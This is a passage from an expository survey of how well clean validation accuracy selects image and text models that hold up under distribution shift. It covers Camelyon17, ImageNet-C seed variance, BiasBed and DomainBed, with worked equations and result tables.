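The transform was not essential to the result. For ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, $R^2$ was still 0.98 without it.

The pattern also held within training runs. Miller and colleagues tested a residual network after each of 350 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, and its checkpoints stayed on the line relating CIFAR-10 accuracy to CIFAR-10.2 accuracy. Models also stayed on this line when early stopping or hyperparameter tuning changed their accuracy.

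If a shift follows such a line, clean selection is nearly optimal. Suppose that an increasing function $h$ predicts every candidate's shifted accuracy from its clean accuracy to within $\epsilon$. Let $c^*$ be the candidate with the highest shifted accuracy and $\hat{c}$, as before, the one that clean selection picks. Then

$$A_{\text{shift}}(\hat{c}) \ge h(A_{\text{clean}}(\hat{c})) - \epsilon \ge h(A_{\text{clean}}(c^*)) - \epsilon \ge A_{\text{shift}}(c^*) - 2\epsilon,$$

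so the selection loss is at most $2\epsilon$. Miller and colleagues conjecture that $\epsilon$ is 1 percentage point for several of these shifts, including the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, as long as the models had ordinary training on the training distribution alone. Clean selection would then lose at most 2 points, apart from errors in measuring clean accuracy.

They also proved that a line appears in a simple mathematical model. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and the shift rescales the clouds and moves their centers in a random direction. When $d$ is large, this direction is almost perpendicular to the one a linear classifier uses to separate the classes. The move therefore has little effect on any classifier, and deviations from the line shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The proof requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier,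 so the line may not hold when a shift changes the features a model relies on.

Miller and colleagues did not recommend working on clean accuracy alone, and they described several exceptions. When they added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, for example, $R^2$ was only 0.44.

### Five hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS, the most striking exception, is a dataset of small image patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue. The task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour tissue from a breast cancer that has spread. Three hospitals supply the training and clean validation images, a fourth supplies the shifted validation set, and a fifth the shifted test set. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so patches from a new hospital look different even when the tissue is similar.

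Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% clean accuracy had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, to 95% at the fifth hospital. A line fitted to clean and fifth-hospital accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.40, and averaging ten runs of each model barely changed it, to 0.39.

The choice of checkpoint changed $R^2$ considerably. Early stopping on clean validation data raised it from 0.39 to 0.77 for the averaged runs, while early stopping on the fourth hospital's images gave 0.46. The paper does not establish the cause, but whether such a plot makes clean accuracy look like a good guide depends partly on whether clean selection has already removed some of the checkpoints.

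Some of the scatter may arise because the test set has only ten slides. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so the test set contains far less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated patches would. When Miller and colleagues imitated this with CIFAR photographs, building large test sets from altered copies of a few images, the fit became much worse.

### A falling trend within each network

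Teney and colleagues looked for a trade-off among models that share most of their weights. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks (121-layer image classifiers) that the data set's creators had trained with different seeds. They froze every layer except the last and re-trained that layer from random weights. Using ten new seeds for each network and one to ten epochs of re-training gave them 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 models.

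They then repeated the 1,000 runs with a method that trains 24 last layers at once and pushes them to rely on different features, for another 24,000 models. If $h$ is the list of features that the frozen network computes from an image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th last layer, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_x \sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h) \cdot \nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how strongly each feature affects the output of layer $i$. When two layers respond to the same features in the same way, the product of their gradients is large, and training makes their responses less similar. Teney and colleagues chose the number of copies and the weight $\lambda = 10$ because these values gave a wide range of clean accuracies. The 24,000 models can therefore show what is possible with these features, but they are not typical of the candidates a developer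 would have.

The researchers plotted the models from each pre-trained network separately. Among the ordinarily trained models, the re-training seed made little difference, but when the number of epochs varied, models with higher clean accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. This trend appeared for nearly all ten networks, although in some cases it is visible only in close-up.

The models trained to rely on different features made the trend much clearer. At lower clean accuracies, clean and shifted accuracy rose together. As clean accuracy rose further, shifted accuracy peaked and then fell. Selecting models on clean accuracy would therefore improve shifted accuracy up to that peak but reduce it beyond.

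For the ordinarily trained models, the effect was small. In the close-up plots for the fourth hospital, each network's clean accuracy spans only about two points, and its shifted accuracy spans a similar range. A developer who chose the number of epochs on clean data would probably lose no more than a few points of shifted accuracy. The choice of pre-trained network mattered far more. At the fifth hospital, the plotted accuracies lie between 45% and 70% for some networks and between 65% and 90% for another, although their clean accuracy was similar.

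### How the choice of models hid the trade-off

Teney and colleagues then replotted the 1,000 ordinary models, keeping only those with ten epochs of re-training and putting all ten pre-trained networks in one plot. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal clean accuracy and widely varying shifted accuracy.

An invented example with two networks shows why. Between the first and tenth epochs, both networks go from 96.5% to 97.5% clean accuracy, while shifted accuracy falls from 72% to 70% in the first network and from 87% to 85% in the second. A plot of the tenth epoch alone has two dots at the same clean accuracy, one at 70% shifted accuracy and the other at 85%, so it can't show the trade-off within each network. Even if the plot included the earlier epochs, pooling the networks would make the two-point fall hard to see against the 15-point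 gap between them.

In a much larger study, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks. The patterns they found included a vertical line but never a falling trend. They had first searched broadly over learning rates and numbers of epochs, and kept four combinations that included the best-performing models for each architecture. This kind of selection can leave out models with lower clean accuracy but higher shifted accuracy.

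Teney and colleagues raise a stronger objection to studies that select models on clean accuracy before looking for a trade-off. They cite Angarano and colleagues, who compared image-classification architectures under distribution shift but kept only the models with the best clean validation accuracy. Such a study cannot find an architecture or method whose robustness comes with lower clean accuracy. Another study reported no correlation between clean and shifted accuracy after tuning every method for clean accuracy, which was then 98 to 99% for all of them. With so little variation in clean accuracy, the researchers had almost no chance of finding a correlation in either direction.

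### Why clean accuracy can reward the wrong feature

In a hypothetical example, a model can judge a patch by tissue structure or by stain color. Stain color is a good clue at the known hospitals because of how they happened to prepare their slides, but it is misleading at a new hospital.

| Feature | Accuracy at known hospitals (%) | Accuracy at a new hospital (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue structure | 80 | 80 |
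| Staining | 90 | 30 |

Clean selection picks the model that uses staining, and the selection loss is 50 points. Models that mix the two features fall in between. If a model classifies a randomly chosen fraction $w$ of patches by staining and the rest by tissue, its clean accuracy is $80 + 10w$ and its shifted accuracy is $80 - 50w$, so each point gained in clean accuracy comes with a loss of five points at the new hospital.

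Giving one model both features does not solve the problem. If the two features make their errors independently, then at the known hospitals the staining is right and the tissue wrong for 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of patches, while the reverse is true for only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The most accurate rule for those hospitals is to follow the staining whenever the features disagree, so training favors the same mistake as selection. More images from the same hospitals would not change these percentages.

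Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, meaning that the model that best meets the training objective is not the best one for shifted data. They proved that it can occur even in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. In their setting, some features have the same relation to the target in clean and shifted data. Others, the spurious features, equal the target plus random noise, and the amount of noise differs between clean and shifted data. When a model's weights are fitted to clean data, adding another spurious feature lowers its error on clean data. It also raises its error on shifted data if the amount of noise in that feature differs enough between the two. The proof assumes that the noise is independent, symmetric and centered on zero, that extreme values are rare, and that no feature is always useless.

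The simplest case has a single spurious feature, equal to the target plus noise, and a target with mean 0 and variance 1. Without the feature, the model can only predict 0, and its mean squared error is 1 on both clean and shifted data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in clean data, the best weight for the feature is 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and the clean error falls to 0.2. If the standard deviation is 2 in shifted data, the error there is (1 − 0.8)² + 0.8² × 2² = 2.6. The feature does harm once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.2. It can therefore do harm just by becoming much less reliable than it was in clean data, even if it still points the right way, unlike the staining in the example above.

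The theorem compares models with different sets of features, so it does not explain what happens from one epoch to the next. Teney and colleagues treat the theorem as secondary because researchers already knew that such reversals were possible in principle, but not whether they occur in real data.

Building in knowledge about the task can weaken the trade-off. Miller and colleagues trained models on patches with randomly altered colors to imitate differences between hospitals. Average accuracy at the new hospital rose considerably, and the line's $R^2$ rose to 0.77, or 0.95 after averaging ten runs of each model. Teney and colleagues note that the best published methods for Camelyon17 also build in such knowledge and exceed the highest clean and shifted accuracies in their own experiments.

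### How common reversals are

Wenzel and colleagues provide the main evidence that reversals are rare. They tested nine architectures on 172 pairs of clean and shifted data sets, including drawings, wildlife photographs and tissue images. Some pairs gave a rising line and others a vertical one. In the rest, either no model did well on the shifted data or clean and shifted accuracy had no clear relation. No pair gave a falling line, so they concluded that raising clean accuracy is still a good strategy. They allowed that trade-offs may exist but thought these "may not be very common in non-adversarially chosen test sets".

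Teney and colleagues tested five data sets besides Camelyon17, this time recording every epoch, and found reversals in four.

| Data set | Task | Relation between clean and shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign abstracts to 172 subject categories, with a shift in time | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Classify birds on backgrounds that mislead in the test | Clear trade-off |
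| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, minimal when training only the last layer |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female, with a shift in time | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Mostly rising |

These results do not show how often reversals occur in practice. Waterbirds is a synthetic data set in which the link between bird and background is reversed on purpose. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the shifted score is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The trade-off in the Yearbook data is small, but it appears among the most accurate models, which are the main candidates when selecting on clean accuracy.

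The two studies are compatible because they mostly compare different candidates. Wenzel and colleagues varied the architecture and fine-tuning method, and across such a wide range, a model that does better on one dataset tends to do better on the others. Teney and colleagues followed single models from epoch to epoch, where the differences are smaller and the last gains may come from features that only work on clean data. A developer could reasonably use clean accuracy to choose an architecture but not trust it to choose the final epoch. Clean and shifted accuracy do not always move in opposite directions within a run, however, since Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 checkpoints stayed on the linear trend between the two throughout training.

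Wenzel and colleagues also compared clean accuracy with other predictors of shifted accuracy. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images added little information beyond clean accuracy, so a distorted validation set may be a poor substitute for images from another hospital. Accuracy on other real shifted data sets was the best predictor. However, selecting models on held-out domains does not always work better, as the results on Zaveri's eight tasks show.

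### Wrong labels and irrelevant features

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified conditions that can make shifted accuracy fall, rather than rise, as clean accuracy rises. They added wrong labels to the training data and trained networks to fit every label. A network can't predict a random error from the features that matter for the task, so it memorizes the example using irrelevant ones, which the paper calls nuisance features. This may do little harm on clean data, but when a shift changes the nuisance features, the network's answers change too.

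Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the correct label. With correct labels, clean and shifted accuracy rose together. With label noise at a rate of 0.5, they moved in opposite directions among models that fitted all the training labels. Among models that did not, because of early stopping, stronger regularization or smaller size, the relation was still positive but weaker. In a second experiment, with colored handwritten digits, shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy at low label noise and fell as clean accuracy rose at high label noise. On these two data sets, a misleading feature did not cause a reversal without wrong labels.

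The accompanying theorem gives a lower bound on the damage for a linear classifier. Suppose that the classifier uses $k$ nuisance features with weights between $m$ and $M$ in size, and that the shift pushes these features against the weights by an average of $s$, with independent random variation of size $\sigma$. Take an example that the classifier labels positive with a score of at most $C$, where $C \le kms$. The probability that the shift reverses this label is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, with

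$$\Gamma = \frac{k\,(ms - C/k)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}.$$

With $m = M = \sigma = 1$, $s = 0.5$ and $C = 5$, the bound is 46% for 20 nuisance features and over 99.99% for 100. It rises because the small pushes add up, while the random variation partly cancels out.

More training data can make the problem worse, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorize. In simulations with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features, clean accuracy rose and shifted accuracy fell as the training set grew, but only when some labels were wrong. In some medical data sets, clean and shifted accuracy also move in opposite directions as the training data grow.

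A label noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, but the results suggest that stopping training before a network memorizes the wrong labels is a practical precaution. They do not explain every reversal, since Teney and colleagues found theirs without adding any wrong labels.

### Whether benchmarks with a strong line can test robustness

If clean accuracy almost determines shifted accuracy on a benchmark, the benchmark may lack the kind of shift that makes clean selection fail. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) argues that this is true of many popular benchmarks used to test whether methods avoid spurious features. Ordinary training often achieves the highest shifted accuracy on these benchmarks, which the paper attributes to shifted data where relying on spurious features does no harm. A shorter paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks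 for Causal Representation Learning*, argues that a benchmark is useful only if the relationship between the spurious features and the label reverses in the shifted data, or the features at least become much less informative. Benchmarks where this relationship reverses do not show a strong positive linear correlation between clean and shifted accuracy.

If this is right, the high $R^2$ values in the table at the start of this section are weak evidence that clean selection is safe under other shifts. But preferring benchmarks without a linear trend also introduces a bias, because a researcher who discards every data set on which clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well will conclude that it predicts poorly. Developers also face mild shifts, such as new photographs of familiar objects, and benchmarks with a strong linear trend may be more realistic tests of those.

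A trend line for a whole data set can also hide a subset on which the trend reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each data set and recorded which shifted examples each model classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, then searched for a subset of those examples on which models with higher clean accuracy did worse. The table gives the largest subset for which the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on the subset was −0.3 or lower.

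| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversal | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41 |
| Objects from another photo collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27 |
| Wildlife at another location (Terra Incognita) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25 |
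| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6 |

Because the program searches for reversals, it can be expected to find some. To guard against chance results, Salaudeen and colleagues tested each subset on models that the search had not used. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often misclassified had a weak positive one, so the reversals do not simply reflect difficult images. The subsets also have recognizable content. Among the chest X-rays, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

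Accuracy on 77% of the X-rays fell as clean accuracy rose, but average accuracy over all the X-rays still rose with clean accuracy (correlation 0.86). For this to happen, accuracy on the other 23% must have risen, on average, by more than 3.3 points for every point it fell on the 77%. A developer who cared only about average accuracy at the new hospital system could still select on clean data, but would be choosing models that do slightly worse for most of its patients and much better for the rest.

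## ImageNet-C and random seeds: models that clean validation cannot tell apart

On the tumour images, models with higher clean accuracy sometimes did worse at a new hospital. Selecting models on clean data can also fail without such a trade-off, because many networks may have the same clean accuracy and differ only on other data. Training one architecture repeatedly with different random seeds is an easy way to produce such networks.

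### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out clean data. This matters for robustness when those models behave differently on shifted data.

One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person is infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so cases grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only this difference. The values $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, as do $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the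 first pair and under 5% with the second. The pair that a fitting program returns depends on the values it starts from.

In the staining example in the previous section, every well-trained model would rely on the same misleading feature, and avoiding it would reduce clean accuracy. In an underspecified problem, some of the equally accurate models may be robust, and a developer who could identify them could choose one without losing clean accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues therefore looked for differences between repeated runs of the same training procedure.

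### Fifty copies of one network

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, consists of distorted copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Its 15 types of distortion include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severity levels, so every image has 75 distorted versions.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pre-trained on Google's JFT images, 30 times from the same checkpoint, varying the seed and how they set the initial weights. The table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across runs, with the four distortions at their highest severity.

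| Test images | ResNet-50, mean (%) | ResNet-50, standard deviation (points) | BiT, mean (%) | BiT, standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.11 | 86.2 | 0.09 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

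For ResNet-50, accuracy on pixelated images varied about 20 times as much as clean accuracy. The limited number of test images can't explain this, because with 50,000 images, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points. Pre-training on a huge data set did not remove the problem, since BiT's accuracy varied by a similar factor on images with altered contrast.

Clean accuracy did little to predict which copies would do well. For both networks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on each distortion included zero. This rules out a strong relation but not a modest one, because with 50 copies the interval includes zero for any measured correlation below about 0.28. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT. BiT's interval (0.13 to 0.71) excluded zero, so selecting BiT copies by clean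 accuracy would have helped somewhat on ObjectNet.

D'Amour and colleagues built a larger sample of 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Each model used a different choice among nearly interchangeable genetic variants. Across the models, the rank correlation between performance on British people, who supplied the training data, and performance on other people was only 0.135.

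The same paper covers ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and differ only in their random initial weights for fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. There were fewer photographs from the new camera, but that doesn't easily explain all of the extra variation. Two of the networks predicted probabilities that were about equally reliable on familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

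### How much a lead in clean accuracy means

Even the small differences in clean accuracy between seeds are mostly noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and separated real differences between them from luck on the test images. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of copies that misclassify image $i$. If the copies are all equally good and their errors on different images are independent, accuracy on $n$ images still varies between copies, with variance

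$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Only variance above this amount is evidence of real differences in quality. Measured clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true clean accuracy was 0.034 points, so real differences accounted for about 8% of the variance. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

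The real differences were larger on shifted data, with standard deviations of 0.18 points on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet and 0.26 on ImageNet Sketch. Clean accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation on any of these sets. Picking the seed with the best clean score would therefore have been close to picking at random, for both clean and shifted accuracy.

However, these spreads are about a tenth of the 2.4 points for severe pixelation, so the effect of the seed depends heavily on the shift. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) repeated the whole training and tuning procedure with new seeds for five models on three tabular data sets and found minimal variation. In contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of language-model fine-tuning, reports that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers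 usually quote.

### Differences that seeds alone can produce

Suppose a researcher trains ResNet-50 once with the standard method and once with a new method that has no effect. If accuracy is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ between seeds, the difference between the two runs has standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. In 95% of such comparisons, the difference is smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about $2.8\sigma$.

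This limit is 0.3 points for clean accuracy. For the distorted images, it is 0.8 points for brightness, 1.9 for motion blur, 2.2 for contrast and 6.7 for pixelation. About one time in 14, the useless method would appear to raise accuracy on pixelated images by 5 points or more, probably with no visible change in clean accuracy. Using one run per method therefore means comparing two draws from overlapping distributions. D'Amour and colleagues similarly conclude from their language-model experiments that the result of a single robustness test describes one checkpoint, not an architecture or learning algorithm.

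Claims about an average over many distortions are safer because the random variation in results on different distortions partly cancels out. If results on the four distortions in the table are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of their average is 0.66 points for ResNet-50, and the limit for comparing two single runs falls to 1.8 points. Training more copies also lowers the limit. For pixelation, it falls from 6.7 points with one seed per method to 3.0 with five seeds and 1.9 with 12.

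The selection loss from choosing among seeds follows from the same figures. Let $m_k$ be the expected best of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ the correlation between clean and shifted accuracy. If both accuracies are normally distributed, the clean winner's shifted accuracy is on average $\rho\, m_k \sigma$ above the mean, while that of the most robust network is $m_k \sigma$ above it. The expected selection loss is therefore

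$$L = (1-\rho)\,m_k\,\sigma.$$

For 50 networks, $m_k$ is about 2.25. If clean accuracy and accuracy on pixelated images were uncorrelated, clean selection would pick an average network, 5.4 points below the best of the 50 on pixelated images. With a correlation of 0.28, the gap would still be 3.9 points.

### BiasBed: fluctuations within and between runs

Accuracy under a shift can also vary widely from one epoch to the next. *BiasBed* (Kalischek et al., 2023) compared ordinary training with seven methods that aim to reduce texture bias, the tendency of image classifiers to recognize objects by their texture instead of their shape, using ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The test images included silhouettes, edge drawings, sketches, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

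They trained networks repeatedly, tested them after every epoch, and applied three selection rules. The first was clean selection, and the second averaged the test scores of the last 30 epochs. The third was an oracle rule that kept the epoch with the best test score. They included it to show how misleading cherry-picking can be. The table gives the results on edge drawings for ordinary training and three of the methods. SagNet and pAdaIN mix the texture statistics of different images inside the network, and InfoDrop suppresses responses to image regions with little shape information.

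| Method | Oracle selection (%) | Clean selection (%) | Average of last 30 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.6 | 22.6 | 22.6 |
| SagNet | 32.7 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| pAdaIN | 29.0 | 22.3 | 22.1 |
| InfoDrop | 31.7 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

InfoDrop beat pAdaIN by 2.7 points under oracle selection and lost to it by 3.3 under clean selection. Mixing the rules would be even more misleading. A paper that used oracle selection for InfoDrop and clean selection for ordinary training would report a gain of 9.1 points, although InfoDrop did worse than ordinary training under each of the three rules.

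For three of the four methods, clean selection gave almost the same result as averaging the late epochs, and for SagNet it did slightly worse. So clean accuracy was little help in choosing the late checkpoint that did best on edge drawings. But a better rule would gain less than the roughly 10 points between oracle and clean selection. The set has only 160 edge drawings, so each is worth 0.6 points, and the best score from 100 epochs on so few images depends heavily on luck.

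Accuracy on edge drawings also varied widely between runs. Under clean selection, the ten InfoDrop networks ranged from 12.5% to 25.0%, while their ImageNet accuracy stayed between 73.1% and 73.7%. Ten networks from ordinary training ranged from 18.1% to 28.7% on the drawings. A comparison using one run of each method could have made InfoDrop appear almost 7 points better or 16 points worse than ordinary training.

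### BiasBed's statistical test

Kalischek and colleagues argue that averaging accuracy across very different data sets is not meaningful, so they compare ranks. On each of $m$ data sets, they rank the $n$ methods by their average score over several runs. If $R_i$ is the average rank of method $i$, the Friedman statistic is

$$\chi_F^2 = \frac{12m}{n(n+1)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i^2 - \frac{n(n+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

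The test statistic is zero when all methods have the same average rank and grows as their ranks separate. A correction then makes the test less conservative. If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test compares every pair of methods, adjusting for the number of comparisons.

The methods differed significantly overall in the Friedman test, but none was significantly better than ordinary training in the Nemenyi test. This remained true when the researchers excluded three data sets made with the same tools as some methods' training images.

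The lack of significant improvements is weak evidence that the methods don't work. With eight methods and the seven remaining data sets, the usual form of the Nemenyi test requires a gap of about four places in average rank to find a significant difference. Ordinary training had an average rank of about 5.4, so a method would have needed an average of about 1.4, which means ranking first on almost every data set. The test also ignores how large a difference in accuracy is. Training on images with randomly altered textures raised accuracy on edge drawings from 22.6% to 58.4%, but this counts only as a better rank on one data set. Making the test much more sensitive would require more data sets, since more runs only make each score more precise.

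### Seed variation in medical imaging claims

Medical-imaging papers often claim that one model is better than another based on a small lead. Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers had more than a 5% probability that the supposedly better method was not better. Their calculation accounted for the limited number of test images but not for variation between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) added seed variation in a simulation.

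In segmentation, a model outlines a structure such as a tumour, and the Dice score measures how well its outline overlaps with the correct one. The standard error of the difference between methods A and B becomes

$$SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2r\,s_A s_B}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

Here $n$ is the number of test images, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores across images, and $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores. The new terms, $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$, are the standard deviations between seeds. Testing on more images shrinks the first part of the formula but leaves the seed terms unchanged.

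Sanchez and colleagues used $s = 0.197$, $r = 0.67$ and $\delta = 0.01$, basing $\delta$ on studies that trained the same model repeatedly. With these values, the formula gives the smallest lead that keeps the probability of a false claim below 5%, shown here in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Test images | Lead needed without seed variation | Lead needed with seed variation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
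| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

A one-point lead between two single runs is therefore inconclusive at any test-set size. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that researchers need leads of more than about 3 points. For classification, even a 6-point lead was not enough with fewer than 300 test images.

These thresholds may be too strict. The repeated-training studies had between 16 and 188 test cases. By Jordan's argument, some of the variation between seeds on such small sets is sampling noise, which the formula counts twice. Sanchez and colleagues also expect less seed variation on large test sets. But robustness claims may need leads larger than these thresholds, because accuracy often varies more between seeds on shifted data.

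The seed terms matter for claims about methods, but a hospital choosing between two finished networks can ignore them because it will use the same networks it tested. A researcher can reduce them by training each method with several seeds. With ten seeds per method, the lead needed with unlimited test images falls from 2.3 points to 0.7.

### Averaging over seeds does not pick a robust network

Reporting the mean and spread over many seeds makes comparisons between methods fairer, but a developer usually has to release one network. If accuracy on pixelated images has a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, about one network in six will score more than 2.4 points below the published mean. Training with more seeds improves the estimate of the mean but doesn't show which network to release.

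Choosing the copy with the best accuracy on pixelated images would help with pixelation, but that copy might be only average on blurred or low-contrast images, because D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracies on different distortions either. A developer who used ImageNet-C's distortions to choose a copy could also no longer use them to test how the model handles unfamiliar distortions.

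Changing the seed also explores only a small part of what a network could learn. Forcing models to rely on different features, as Teney and colleagues did on the tumour images, explores more. According to *Predicting Is Not Understanding*, ordinary training misses most of these features, and combining the best of them gave higher accuracy on shifted data. But clean validation accuracy cannot identify the best features for shifted data without further information or assumptions.

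The rising lines that Miller and colleagues found could justify one such assumption, but they come from models whose clean accuracies differ widely. Copies that differ only in their seed have almost the same clean accuracy, so even a line that fits very well can't be used to predict which copies will fall above it and which below.

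## DomainBed: the same methods ranked under three selection rules

Choosing a robust network from many with the same clean accuracy requires a further assumption about the data it will be used on. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection rule depends on such an assumption, about how the test data relate to the training data, and that nobody can test it in advance. They built the DomainBed benchmark and used it to compare nine training methods under three selection rules. On one of its data sets, the choice of rule determined whether a well-known method had any advantage over ordinary training.

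DomainBed is a benchmark for domain generalization. A domain is a set of examples from one source, such as photographs from one camera or scans from one hospital. In domain generalization, a developer has labelled data from several training domains and wants a network that works in a new domain, from which no data are available. The developer hopes that some patterns found in all the training domains will also hold in the new one.

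### The three rules and their assumptions

Training-domain validation is clean selection with several sources of data. The developer splits each training domain into training and validation parts, pools the validation parts, and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pool. This makes sense if the training and test examples have similar distributions. In theory, a classifier's error in the test domain is at most its error in the training domains plus terms that include the distance between the two distributions. This bound is weak when that distance is large.

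Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the move to a new domain. With three training domains, the developer trains three networks for each hyperparameter setting, each on two of the domains, and measures each network's accuracy on the domain left out. If $A_d(\lambda)$ is the accuracy on domain $d$ of a network that was trained with setting $\lambda$ on the other training domains, the rule picks

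$$\hat{\lambda} = \arg\max_\lambda \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} A_d(\lambda),$$

where $D$ is the number of training domains. The developer then trains a final network with this setting on all of them. The underlying assumption is that the training and test domains are random draws from one larger population of domains. The search takes $D$ training runs per setting instead of one, and each of those runs has one domain fewer than the final network.

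Oracle selection needs no assumption about how the training and test domains are related, because its validation data come from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 queries of these data, one for each hyperparameter setting. They trained every network for the same number of steps and considered only its final checkpoint, since early stopping would have required many more queries (200 with ten checkpoints per setting). Oracle scores can be too high, because the researcher has seen test data, or too low, because the query limit leaves fewer models to choose from.

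### 45,900 networks

DomainBed's first release had seven image data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn, trained on the others, and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method. They used 80% of each domain for training or final testing and 20% for selection, so even under oracle selection, the reported accuracy came from images that had not been used for selection. They ran the study three times with new hyperparameter settings, starting weights and data splits, so their standard errors include variation from the random hyperparameter search. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

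The scores below come from the first version of the paper, published in July 2020. Later DomainBed scores differ a little. For example, *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 65.7% for ordinary training on Office-Home with leave-one-domain-out selection, compared with 67.3% in the first version.

This table gives the accuracy of ordinary training in the hidden domain, averaged over the domains of each data set.

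| Data set | What differs between domains | Clean selection (%) | Leave-one-domain-out (%) | Oracle selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between color and label | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation of handwritten digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS | Photo collection | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| PACS | Style (photo, art, cartoon, sketch) | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home | Style of pictures of everyday objects | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
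| Terra Incognita | Location of wildlife cameras | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet | Style, with 345 classes | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
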